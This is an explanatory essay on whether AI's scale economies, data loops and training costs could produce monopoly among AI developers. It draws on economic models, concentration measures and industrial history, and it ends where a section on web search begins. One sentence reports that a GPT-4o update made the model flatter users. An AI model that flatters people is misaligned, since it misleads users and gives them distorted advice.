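# AI and Market Dominance: Could Scale Advantages Eliminate the Alternatives?

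## What market dominance means and how AI might produce it

A firm dominates a market when it makes most of the sales and can raise prices, or let quality fall, without losing many customers. A few firms can also hold that position together. Railways, oil, telephones and web search have all had dominant firms. Artificial intelligence (AI) may have them too, because a leading AI system costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to supply to one more customer.

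*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, presents a strong version of the worry. It argues that five companies already control the foundation models that people increasingly rely on, which are large AI models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. It says that advantages in AI compound until they "systematically eliminate competition over time", and that the result will be nearly impossible to reverse. *AI and the Economy* (2026), an economic survey, leans the other way, arguing that market leaders have rarely kept their place for good and that AI may concentrate some industries while opening others to newcomers.

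### The claim as a chain

People who expect AI to end in monopoly are usually making four claims at once:

1. Advantages of scale give one firm, or a few, a lead.
2. The lead grows into dominance.
3. Dominance removes the alternatives. An alternative may be another supplier, another kind of system, or a way of doing the task without AI.
4. With the alternatives gone, the economy becomes fragile or the dominance becomes entrenched. Fragility is exposure to large, simultaneous failures because many users depend on the same thing. Entrenchment is dominance that lasts because the dominant firm can block rivals or shape the rules, even when better options exist.

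Each link can fail on its own. Someone who gives every step a 70 percent chance, assuming that the steps before it have happened, should give the full chain only about 24 percent. (The 70 is purely for illustration.)

Economists speak of economies of scale when average cost falls as output grows. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute AI's economies of scale to the very high cost of initially training a model, compared with the much lower cost of adapting it to each field and the low cost of each use. Training costs have grown mainly because of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. That is $130 per customer for a firm with one million customers, but only $1.30 for a firm with 100 million. The firm with more customers can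 charge less or spend the difference on a better model. In the extreme case, called a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market at lower total cost than two or more could. But size does not always help this much. Each addition of user data may improve a model less than the last, and Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can then favour the firm that is behind.

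A lead can also disappear. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of the other frontier models (the most capable foundation models of the time). By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. A market tips, or shifts to one or a few dominant firms, only if the lead reinforces itself faster than rivals catch up.

Switching costs, which are the money, time or risk a customer bears in changing supplier, can contribute to market dominance. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) builds on older theory in which firms first invest in winning customers, then profit from them once leaving has become hard. The paper adds that a customer who notices a model doing harm but cannot easily switch puts little pressure on the seller to fix it. Both effects are weak where a business can replace one model with another in an afternoon.

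Dominance does not always eliminate competitors. A leader may share its market for years with small specialists and with open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Losing the alternatives might also do little damage if the surviving system is reliable and new competitors can still enter the market.

Fragility can arise even without a dominant firm. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, warn that financial firms relying on the same data and models could all react the same way in a crisis. That might happen even with half a dozen vendors, if they had all trained their models on much the same data.

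The worst outcome that people discuss under this heading goes well beyond monopoly, since a firm could charge monopoly prices for decades without coming close to it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for this outcome: AI enables a small group to gain power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the arrangement then sustains itself so that nobody can contest or reverse it.

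### How alternatives disappear

The simplest way for an alternative to disappear is for a rival to close or sell itself, though in AI a sale may happen without a formal acquisition. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and mention similar ones between Amazon and Adept and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai.

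A rival can also stay in business but offer little alternative, because it depends on the leader or behaves like it. Through its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's cloud computing while developing competing models of its own. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. Similar behaviour is harder to spot than dependence set out in a contract. If two independent firms sell models that make the same mistakes, a customer gains little safety by switching between them or using both.

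People's ability to work without AI is another alternative that could disappear. Stead and Hobbs list dependence on AI systems as one route to entrenchment, and suggest that it can come about simply "because alternatives disappear". Workplace rules can speed this up. Korinek and Vipra describe some US hospitals where nurses may disregard an algorithm's assessment of a patient if a doctor approves, but face penalties if the algorithm turns out to have been right. A nurse there may follow the algorithm even when she knows it is wrong. After some years, a hospital could still employ plenty of nurses but have few with practice in making their own assessments.

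Sales figures show when a rival closes, but not when it depends on the dominant firm, because it still reports its own sales. They don't measure the loss of human skill at all.

### Who supplies AI, and who uses it

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides AI supply into five layers. The bottom layer is chips, meaning specialised processors and their fast memory, from firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix. The second is cloud computing, where companies such as Amazon and Microsoft put the chips into data centres and rent out the capacity. The third is data, which covers text, images, audio and video from public and private collections, along with the tools for handling them. The fourth is foundation models, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build from these inputs. The top layer is what most people mean by AI, applications such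 as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that screen loan requests.

Dominance could take a different form in each layer. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* links chips to dependence on a few suppliers, data to exclusive deals that shut out new developers, and applications to default settings and bundling.

Many of the largest firms work in several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Frost and colleagues had a language model read the annual filings of the big US-listed AI firms and found that the average firm worked in about two layers in the early 2000s and, more recently, in three to four. A firm that sells both cloud capacity and models has a reason to favour its own models. It may even shut rivals out by denying them an input or a route to customers, which is called foreclosure. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which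 control of computing and data leads to better models, which bring in more data. Korinek and Vipra note that integration can also lower prices, because a merged firm can drop some of the profit margins that separate firms would each add on the way to the customer.

All of this concerns firms that develop AI. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identified 1,246 of them in 32 economies. Far more firms only use AI, and dominance among them is a separate question. A supermarket chain that forecasts demand with a rented model might take sales from corner shops even if fifty developers were competing to supply the model. Conversely, one developer could dominate the sale of models while thousands of small firms used its product to challenge large ones. But dominance among developers can also affect competition among the firms that use their models. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo,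 Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of competitors that had to wait.

### Concentration, market power and contestability

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of the sales in a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market:

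40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The firm with 40 percent has four times the sales of the smallest but contributes sixteen times as much to the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent merged, the index would rise by 400 to 3,400, and the agencies would presume that the merger harms competition unless the firms could show otherwise. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports that the agencies confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect, despite speculation that the Trump administration would drop them.

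The index depends heavily on how one defines the firm and the market. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft had 30 percent. Counted as separate firms, they contribute 2,421 points to the index. But both were selling OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and combining their shares on that basis gives 4,761.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed an index of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, which is very low. When the same releases are grouped by country, the Chinese and American shares alone contribute around 4,000 to the index.

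Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices higher, or quality lower, than competition would allow. Concentration is often a poor guide to it, because a firm may have a large market share by being better or cheaper. Economists therefore also look at the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit). *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average markup among US firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61. The median markup did not change, so the rise came from the firms with the highest markups.

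*Macroeconomics and Market Power* (Syverson, 2019) reviews the disputes over such estimates, including the use of accounting data to produce them. Markups are also hard to interpret for AI, because a developer that charges $10 for output that costs $4 to generate has a markup of 2.5 but still loses money if the $6 margins never add up to the cost of training the model.

The HHI does not track how individual firms' shares change over time. If, a year later, the smallest of the four firms had risen to 40 percent and the largest had fallen to 10, the index would still be 3,000, although the leader had lost three quarters of its share. Contestability is how easily a newcomer can enter a market and take customers from the firms already there, and the OECD regards it as the critical issue in AI. A concentrated market can be highly contestable. When products are close substitutes, even two sellers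 may undercut each other until the price is close to marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra saw something like this in 2024 among the leading AI developers, whose prices barely covered their running costs. By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had put a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, though only by spending heavily.

Some sellers may have room to charge more even in a fragmented market. Akimitsu found a concentration index of only about 1,150 for model usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers reach hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the same service, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. This is weak evidence of how many users a seller would lose by raising its price, because the study compares different models, and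 expensive ones may keep their customers by being better.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have approached the links of the chain with very different methods, and no single method covers all of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Which assumptions lead to monopoly and which to lasting rivalry | Whether the assumptions hold for AI |
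| Industrial history | How long leaders lasted in earlier industries, and what unseated them | Whether AI will follow the same course |
| Statistics on firms | Whether firms that adopt AI grow faster, and whether large ones gain most | On their own, whether AI caused the growth, since thriving firms may adopt it sooner |
| Data on the sale of AI models | Prices, new entrants and changes of leader | Private contracts, and usually profits |
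| Legal and financial records | Who controls an input, and on what terms | How the market would have developed without the deal |
| Experiments | Whether competing AI systems behave alike under controlled conditions | How often the likeness matters in real markets |
| Incident reports | That a shared failure happened, and whom it affected | How common such failures are, since many go unreported |
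| Forecasts and scenarios | What informed people expect, and by what route dominance could last | Whether it will happen |

Little public data exists on sales, which seem to be the most direct test of dominance among developers. The OECD notes that market shares are hard to obtain, and many researchers rely on data from OpenRouter instead. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenRouter publishes only the top 20 applications for each model and that some applications keep their usage private. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Google does not appear in the data. OpenRouter's customers also probably switch models more readily than most, since easy switching is one of the service's attractions.

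## Economic models of competition between AI developers

Because few sales figures are available, economists and legal scholars who study whether AI will become a monopoly rely largely on costs. They start from what developers must spend and work out how many could stay in business. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how fast training costs will grow and how cheaply a rival can catch up.

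### Natural monopoly

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when its costs are subadditive. If C(Q) is the cost to one firm of producing a quantity Q, this means that splitting production between two firms always raises the total cost:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a model costs $100 million and answering a query costs a tenth of a cent. One firm answering 100 billion queries would spend $200 million, half on training and half on running the model. Two firms answering 50 billion queries each would spend $300 million in total, because each would have to train its own model. Narechania (2022) applied this reasoning to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*.

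Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, where they point out that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to produce a natural monopoly. If a ping-pong ball factory is already at full capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Airlines and power plants also look like natural monopolies in theory but turned out not to be. An AI developer can copy a trained model for nothing, but it needs more chips to answer more queries, and each query is coming to require more computation. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task than a simple chatbot does. If each query in the example cost a full cent, one firm would spend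 $1.1 billion and two would spend $1.2 billion between them. A second firm would then raise the total cost by 9 percent, compared with 50 percent before.

The definition also covers too much. Almost all software is cheap to copy and would therefore count as a natural monopoly, yet many software markets have several sellers. Narechania concedes that duplicating a program wastes less than duplicating a power plant and an electric grid, because a program costs little to write by comparison. McNish (2026), by contrast, thinks economists have narrowed the term until natural monopoly is "possible to describe in theory but non-existent in the real world", and he proposes a five-part test for deciding which products to regulate as one.

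In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) emphasize what a newcomer would have to pay for. Training data used to be mostly free, but websites have begun to block developers or charge them. Google paid $2.1 billion for the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, partly to collect health data. A newcomer would also have to pay for compute. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge for each broad use, such as generating language or images.

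They also doubt that open-weight models will change this. A firm that builds on such a model still has to rent computing from one of the big cloud companies, which sell competing models. The licence may also restrict the firm. For example, anyone using Meta's Llama models in an application with more than 700 million users needs Meta's approval. They also point to the web browser Firefox, whose innovations ended up in Chrome, Safari and Edge while its own market share shrank. The cloud argument seems the strongest, since hardly any newcomer will ever have 700 million users. The prediction that one or a few models will dominate has so far looked wrong for language models, since many laboratories soon overtook GPT-4, but one or a few models could still end up with most of the sales.

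The research organisation RAND examined the same question at about that time in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024). The report drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapted them to the way developers produce foundation models, and applied them to the market of the time. It covered only the models themselves, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Goldstein and Salib count it among several assessments made too early to take account of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, or of the cheap open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

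In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) found a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models, and expected intense competition among the rest. By November 2024, about a year later, they were describing fierce competition at the frontier as well. They still thought that concentration was a danger, but one that depended on whether training costs grew faster than the market, which they do not claim to know. Spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling every year. As each generation costs more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, and Korinek and Vipra suspect that realising this helped push Inflection, Adept and Character.ai into their deals with larger companies. But the market also grows, because better models can do more jobs for more customers.

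### How many developers a market can hold

A textbook model of free entry shows how this race could play out. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to train its model and a marginal cost c for each unit it sells. If all the firms together sell Q units, the price is P = a − bQ, so the price falls as they sell more. Each of n identical firms decides how much to sell, taking the sales of the others as given. In equilibrium the price exceeds marginal cost by (a − c)/(n + 1), each firm sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, and its profit is

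S/(n + 1)² − F, where S = (a − c)²/b

S is the size of the market, which grows when there are more customers or they are willing to pay more. A monopolist would earn a quarter of S before paying for training. Firms enter until one more would make a loss, so the number of firms, n, is the largest for which n + 1 is at most √(S/F), where F is the cost of training.

| Market size S | Training cost F | √(S/F) | Firms |
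|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

When the training cost rises from 1 to 4, the number of firms falls from nine to four. If the market also becomes four times as large, it can support nine again.

Small differences in growth add up quickly. This example starts with the nine firms in the first row and assumes that training costs grow 3.09-fold a year, the rate that Korinek and Vipra give for spending on frontier compute. If the market doubles every year, it will have room for only four firms after three years; if it quadruples, it will have room for thirteen. Nobody can observe S directly, and revenue is a poor substitute because a price war can shrink it while the market is growing.

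Costs are subadditive in every row of the table, including the rows with nine firms, so a market can be a natural monopoly by the textbook definition and still support nine competitors. In the first row, the total benefit to customers and owners is larger with nine firms than with one (40.5 against 36.5), even though nine firms pay for training nine times over, because a monopolist's high price would put off so many customers. The total benefit would be greatest with four firms.

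The model assumes that competition is fairly mild. If two firms sold identical products and undercut each other until prices fell to running costs, neither would ever earn back its training cost. A second firm that foresaw this would stay out, so the market would support only one firm, however large the market grew.

This makes the low prices of 2024 hard to interpret. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which competed at a loss for years until most of them gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* objects that lasting market power has yet to appear, several years into the boom. This is a fair objection to predictions of a quick monopoly but a weaker one to Korinek and Vipra, since one would also expect heavy losses and low prices before a shake-out.

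A shake-out is less likely to leave a single developer if customers want different things. Goldstein and Salib note that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may write better code while another is better at mathematics. A developer with loyal customers can keep some of them while charging somewhat more than its running costs, and that margin helps pay for training. Some customers may also keep paying for two models.

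### When developers choose how much to spend

Developers choose how much to spend on training, although the table shows that cost as a given. The economist John Sutton analysed this kind of spending, which he called an endogenous sunk cost, in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. It is endogenous because the firm chooses the amount, and sunk because the firm cannot get the money back if it leaves the market. His standard examples are advertising and research.

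Sutton argues that a larger market offers a larger reward for having the best product, so firms respond to growth by trying to outspend one another. If competition always pushed training budgets up to one twenty-fifth of S, the square root of S/F would always be 5, and the market would have four firms whether S was 100 or 10,000. Growth would increase training budgets without adding competitors.

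If Sutton's argument applies to AI, there is much less reason to share Korinek and Vipra's hope that a growing market will make room for more developers, because growth would also drive up the cost of training. Training budgets so far are consistent with this. Goldstein and Salib put the training cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost closer to $1 billion. Sales also grew fast over that period.

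But spending wars of this kind happen only if money buys quality and customers care enough about quality to switch. AI developers can be unusually confident that spending will improve their models, because researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict how much a model's performance will improve with more training compute. Korinek and Vipra note that these laws make investment less risky. The improvements are expensive, though. According to Goldstein and Salib, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute.

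Whether customers will switch for a small improvement probably depends on the job. Someone who wants help with a birthday speech has little reason to pay for the best model, but a software company might pay a lot for one that makes slightly fewer mistakes if a single mistake can ruin a day's work. Sutton's argument is therefore more convincing for demanding uses than for the market as a whole. It also concerns only the number of firms at the top, so a market with four firms that spend heavily can still have many smaller ones selling cheaper, simpler products.

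### Learning from users

User data could also strengthen a leader. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a loop in which the first seller learns from its customers' queries, improves its model and attracts more customers, until no rival can catch up. Economists have built formal models of such loops, and the results depend heavily on whether a firm ever runs out of things to learn.

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, model two firms that take turns investing in quality. Customers prefer the better product, so each firm's share depends on the gap in quality between them. To raise its quality by x, a firm must spend

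γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

Here D is the firm's share of customers in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovation, and α is the importance of user data. The second term creates the loop. Under that term, a firm with 90 percent of the customers pays 0.1αx, while its rival, with 10 percent, pays 0.9αx for the same improvement.

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market nearly always tips. The quality gap can start anywhere from −1 to 1, and at either end one firm has all the customers. They prove that the range of starting gaps from which neither firm ever takes the whole market shrinks exponentially as the number of periods grows. If α and γ are both 0.5 and the game lasts 20 periods, fewer than 2 percent of the possible starting gaps lie in that range. After the market has tipped, both firms nearly stop innovating. The loser has little reason to innovate because it knows the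 winner could match any improvement at lower cost, so the winner faces little threat. The winner may also be able to use its data to enter a related market and tip that too.

All this assumes that quality can rise without limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller explain that if quality had a ceiling, the leader would eventually get stuck near it while the follower went on improving. The follower would need to keep selling something in the meantime, or it would have no data to learn from.

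*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) assumes a ceiling on how much a firm can learn from its customers. In its model, a product's value to customers is its basic quality plus whatever the firm has learned from past customers. Suppose that two products have the same basic quality. The established firm has already learned all it can, which adds 5 to its product's value. The newcomer has learned nothing yet but makes better use of data, and could eventually add 8. At first it has to offer a discount of at least 5, but once it has learned all it can, it will be 3 ahead in every later period. If it learns quickly and can afford the early losses, it will take the market. But a ceiling on learning does not guarantee competition by itself, because a newcomer that could never offer more than the established firm would not get in, even though the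 established firm had stopped improving.

Hagiu and Wright also separate learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps uses data from all drivers to predict traffic for everyone. Google's Nest thermostat learns what temperature one household likes, which doesn't improve the product for other households but makes that household less willing to buy a different thermostat. A chatbot that remembers someone's projects and preferences would have a similar effect. Switching becomes harder the longer the person uses it, even if the developer never trains a model on those conversations. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright judge that data usually locks customers in less firmly than ordinary network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

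Gans's result, that user data can favour the firm that is behind, applies when the benefit of additional data falls quickly enough. Suppose a model's quality rises by one point each time its number of users grows tenfold. A leader that grows from 100 million users to 110 million gains 0.04 points, while a follower that grows from 10 million to 20 million gains 0.3 points. The same number of new users improves the follower's model about seven times as much, so the follower has more reason to compete for them.

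Most of the evidence on how quickly the benefit of more data falls comes from search engines, and it is mixed. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite work by McAfee and colleagues, who found that more data kept improving search results even at the scale of the whole web. They also discuss a study by Chiou and Tucker, who found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their records for a shorter time. Prüfer and Schottmüller argue that this does not refute their model, because the change helped to hide users' identities without reducing the total amount of click data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) argues that competition authorities have overstated the problem for generative AI.

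Goldstein and Salib think the debate about user data is out of date. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. In mathematics, for example, a program can check the answer. This kind of training requires a good supply of problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, which a developer's own engineers can build. Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant". It can even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter people, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to too much training on user preferences.

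They are probably right that the loop across users is weak. Korinek and Vipra, who worry more about monopoly, had already judged in 2024 that user data was not the main source of improvement. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, α would then be close to zero, and at zero their proof gives no reason to expect the market to tip.

However, developers must pay for the virtual environments and for the compute that models use while practising in them. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the advantage of having many users but raise the fixed cost of competing, and in the free-entry model, higher fixed costs leave room for fewer firms. Reinforcement learning also doesn't remove the advantage of personalisation, because a chatbot can learn a customer's habits however it was trained.

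Goldstein and Salib concede that user data might become important again for work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician, for example, might have to watch real jobs by video and tell a person what to do. They ask whether that person would be a user or a teacher paid by the developer. The answer matters because a developer can hire teachers without having any customers, whereas user data comes most easily to the firm with the most users.

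### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that few customers need the very best model. They accept that only a few companies work at the frontier, but say that other developers, many of which release open-weight models, reach the same level about six months later at a fraction of the cost. On this view, a leader can charge high prices only for tasks that the followers' models cannot yet do.

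Vipra and Korinek, on the opposing side, also predicted in 2023 that a few developers would dominate the frontier and that the market behind it would be competitive. The two sides disagree about how many customers would be content with a model that is six months old.

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why it is cheap to follow the leading AI developers. First, training methods keep improving, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to researchers at Epoch AI. Second, frontier performance is so expensive that a developer can save a great deal by accepting a slightly weaker model. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model for just over $5 million.

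The halving rate alone does not come close to that figure. It would reduce $100 million to about $59 million after six months and to $18 million after 20 months, roughly the time between the two models. So if a follower wants to be only six months behind, most of its savings must come from accepting a weaker model. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget and six months of improvements in methods would reach about 84 percent of the leader's performance. This is only a rough guide, since the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, and its usefulness at work may not improve at the same rate. That level of performance would be enough for many customers, but perhaps not for a software company that loses a day's work to each mistake.

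The $5 million also leaves out the cost of the research DeepSeek needed to discover how to train such a model so cheaply, as the research firm SemiAnalysis objected. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. The first point is fair. The second holds for a company that would be satisfied with V3, but a follower has to match a better model every year, and it cannot count on someone else publishing the method each time.

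The same omission weakens Goldstein and Salib's claim that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models with expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. Those figures would leave about $7 billion in profit, yet Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier companies are losing money, probably because of heavy investment in research and growth. OpenAI was therefore probably spending at least another $7 billion on other things, though the numbers are rough and come from different years. Some of that money may have gone to winning customers. Any part spent on research that every frontier developer must do to stay competitive belongs in the fixed cost, which could make that cost several times larger than $1 billion.

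### Can followers afford to keep following?

Fast followers limit a leader's prices only while someone funds them. Suppose a follower spends $50 million on a model that will be out of date in six months. If it keeps half of its revenue after running costs, it needs $100 million in sales in that time to break even. If it keeps only 5 percent, it needs $1 billion. Competition among followers should push them towards the lower margin, because their products are the most alike. Breaking even is harder still for a follower that lets anyone download its model, since other companies can sell access to it without paying for the training.

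Some followers don't need to make money from their models. Korinek and Vipra describe how Meta began giving its Llama models away when they were too weak to compete with the leading models. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising, and free models also helped the people who make content for its social networks. Llama did not have to make a profit as long as Meta benefited in that way. But a company can withdraw this kind of support for reasons unrelated to AI customers. Goldstein and Salib describe the low prices that followers charge but give no figures for what followers earn, which leaves a gap in the argument that such competition will continue "indefinitely".

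Leaders face a version of this problem too. If followers release a nearly equivalent model six months later, the leader has about six months to charge prices high enough to recover its training costs. If that became impossible, some leaders would drop out or spend less, and followers would have less to copy.

Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario with this difficulty. In 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and a profit margin of about 1 percent, because competition has driven prices down almost to the cost of running the models. Each company would have $100 billion a year left, but if prices barely cover running costs, it would have to pay for training and research out of that money. Korinek and Vipra observe that extending past trends would lead to trillion-dollar models by about 2030, although they warn against relying on such projections. If training in 2045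 cost even a fifth of that, or $200 billion a year, all four companies would lose money, and the market could not support four of them at those prices.

Followers also depend on leaders for knowledge. One way to train a cheap model is to have it imitate a better model's answers, which developers call distillation. Vipra and Korinek mention an early case, the open model Alpaca, whose makers trained it on a closed model's outputs. Followers can also read the leaders' research and hire their staff. They can do these things only as far as the leaders allow, and the leaders now share less. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which fierce competition ended the practice.

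A company cannot sell a model without letting customers see its answers, so it can't shut followers out completely. But it could delay releasing its best model and use it internally, for instance to speed up its own research. How much that would hurt followers depends on where their progress comes from. If every leading model were withheld, followers could still benefit from published improvements in training methods, but they would immediately lose the ability to train on the leading models' answers, which is called distillation. Goldstein and Salib do not separate these two sources of progress. One test would be whether followers fall further behind after a leader restricts access to its models.

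## How earlier industries became concentrated, and whether it lasted

Industrial history offers a rough check on these models. Many industries started out crowded and ended up with a handful of firms. Some of those firms stayed dominant for decades, while others lost their position within a few years.

### Shakeouts

When a new product appears, firms often rush to make it, and then most of them leave while sales are still rising. Economists call this mass exit a shakeout and have documented it in a wide range of US manufacturing industries.

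Car making is the classic example of an industry becoming concentrated. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of every make of car sold commercially in the United States from 1895 to 1966. In 1907, 82 firms entered the industry. The number of producers peaked at 272 in 1909 and had fallen to nine by 1941, even though the market for cars grew strongly. Entry then slowed from about 15 firms a year between 1911 and 1922 to only 15 in total over the next 44 years. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of the industry's cars in 1911. After 1930, those two and Chrysler made more than 80 percent.

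Klepper's explanation is that large firms gain more from each improvement in production. Suppose a change to the assembly line saves $10 per car and costs $50,000 to develop. A firm making 100,000 cars a year saves $1 million, while a firm making 1,000 cars saves $10,000 and has little reason to bother. Leaving out random setbacks, a firm's profit in Klepper's model is

(p − c + a·g(r))·q − r − m

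Here p is the price, c is the average cost before the firm's own improvements, r is its spending on research, a·g(r) is the saving per car from that research, q is the number of cars it makes, and m is the cost of expanding. Because the saving applies to every car a firm makes, larger firms gain more from research and spend more on it.

Rivals copy each improvement after one period, so no firm can keep profiting from an old invention. But the larger firms keep finding the next improvement first, and prices fall as costs do. Eventually even a skilled newcomer would lose money at the size it has to start at, so firms stop entering. Small and less skilled producers then leave as the price drops below their costs. Expanding quickly is expensive, so firms that entered early have an advantage because they had longer to grow.

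The same arithmetic applies to AI, since a saving on each query is worth most to the developer that answers the most queries. The car market grew throughout the shakeout Klepper describes, which is another reason to doubt that a growing market will make room for more AI developers.

Experience mattered as well as size. When television arrived, the United States had 265 radio producers. Slides from a lecture by Klepper report that the larger and more experienced ones were more likely to start making televisions and lasted longer when they did. Drug and chemical companies likewise led in penicillin. If AI follows this pattern, large software and cloud companies will have an advantage over start-ups. In the car industry, though, people who had worked for existing car makers founded many of the strongest new firms. Some AI founders have a similar background, including the former OpenAI employees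 who started Anthropic.

Other economists attribute shakeouts to a single invention. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, studied American tyre makers, many of which went out of business in the 1920s. They traced the exits to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, after finding that car sales did not explain them. Firms that failed to adopt the machine had to leave the industry. If Klepper is right, the AI firms that grow large first are hard to catch, but if one invention drives the shakeout, a smaller developer that adopts it early could outlast a larger one that does not.

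### Can governments wait?

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, built a formal model of this cycle to ask when a government should intervene. In the model, firms enter with high costs. At random times, some discover how to produce on a large scale, which lowers their costs, and the small firms gradually leave the market until only large ones remain.

What the government should do depends on how much bigger the successful firms become. If the difference is enormous, small firms earn almost nothing from their current sales and enter mainly for the chance to win most of the market later. Economists call this competition *for* the market. If the difference is modest, current sales matter too, and firms also compete *in* the market from the start.

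In the model, a government promotes competition by subsidising small firms. Beraja and Buera find that when large firms are enormously bigger than small ones, the government can wait, as long as it commits to do whatever is necessary if the industry becomes too concentrated. The promise of later support is enough to attract newcomers, because they care about later profits. But if the government cannot credibly promise such large subsidies, it has to support small firms early as well. It also has to be ready to act early if the first firm to grow large can force the others out and antitrust law does not prevent this.

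Beraja and Buera then looked at 155 digital and AI industries, using data on venture-backed firms. In the typical industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th percentile, compared with 33 times among car makers at that industry's peak. They conclude that most digital and AI industries need less early support than the car industry did.

This comparison is fragile. The data group firms by number of employees, and the top group runs from 251 to 10,000, so a firm with 300 employees counts as the same size as one with 9,000. The car figures come from an almanac that lists at most about 55 makers in a year, while a fuller source lists about 275. Most of the missing makers were small, so the real gap between large and small car makers was probably wider than 33 to 1 and may have exceeded 40 to 1. Beraja and Buera acknowledge the missing firms and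 say they wanted only a sense of the magnitudes, because their model is too simple for precise estimates. They also assume that large firms never leave the industry, so their model cannot predict how long dominance would last.

### Google and web search

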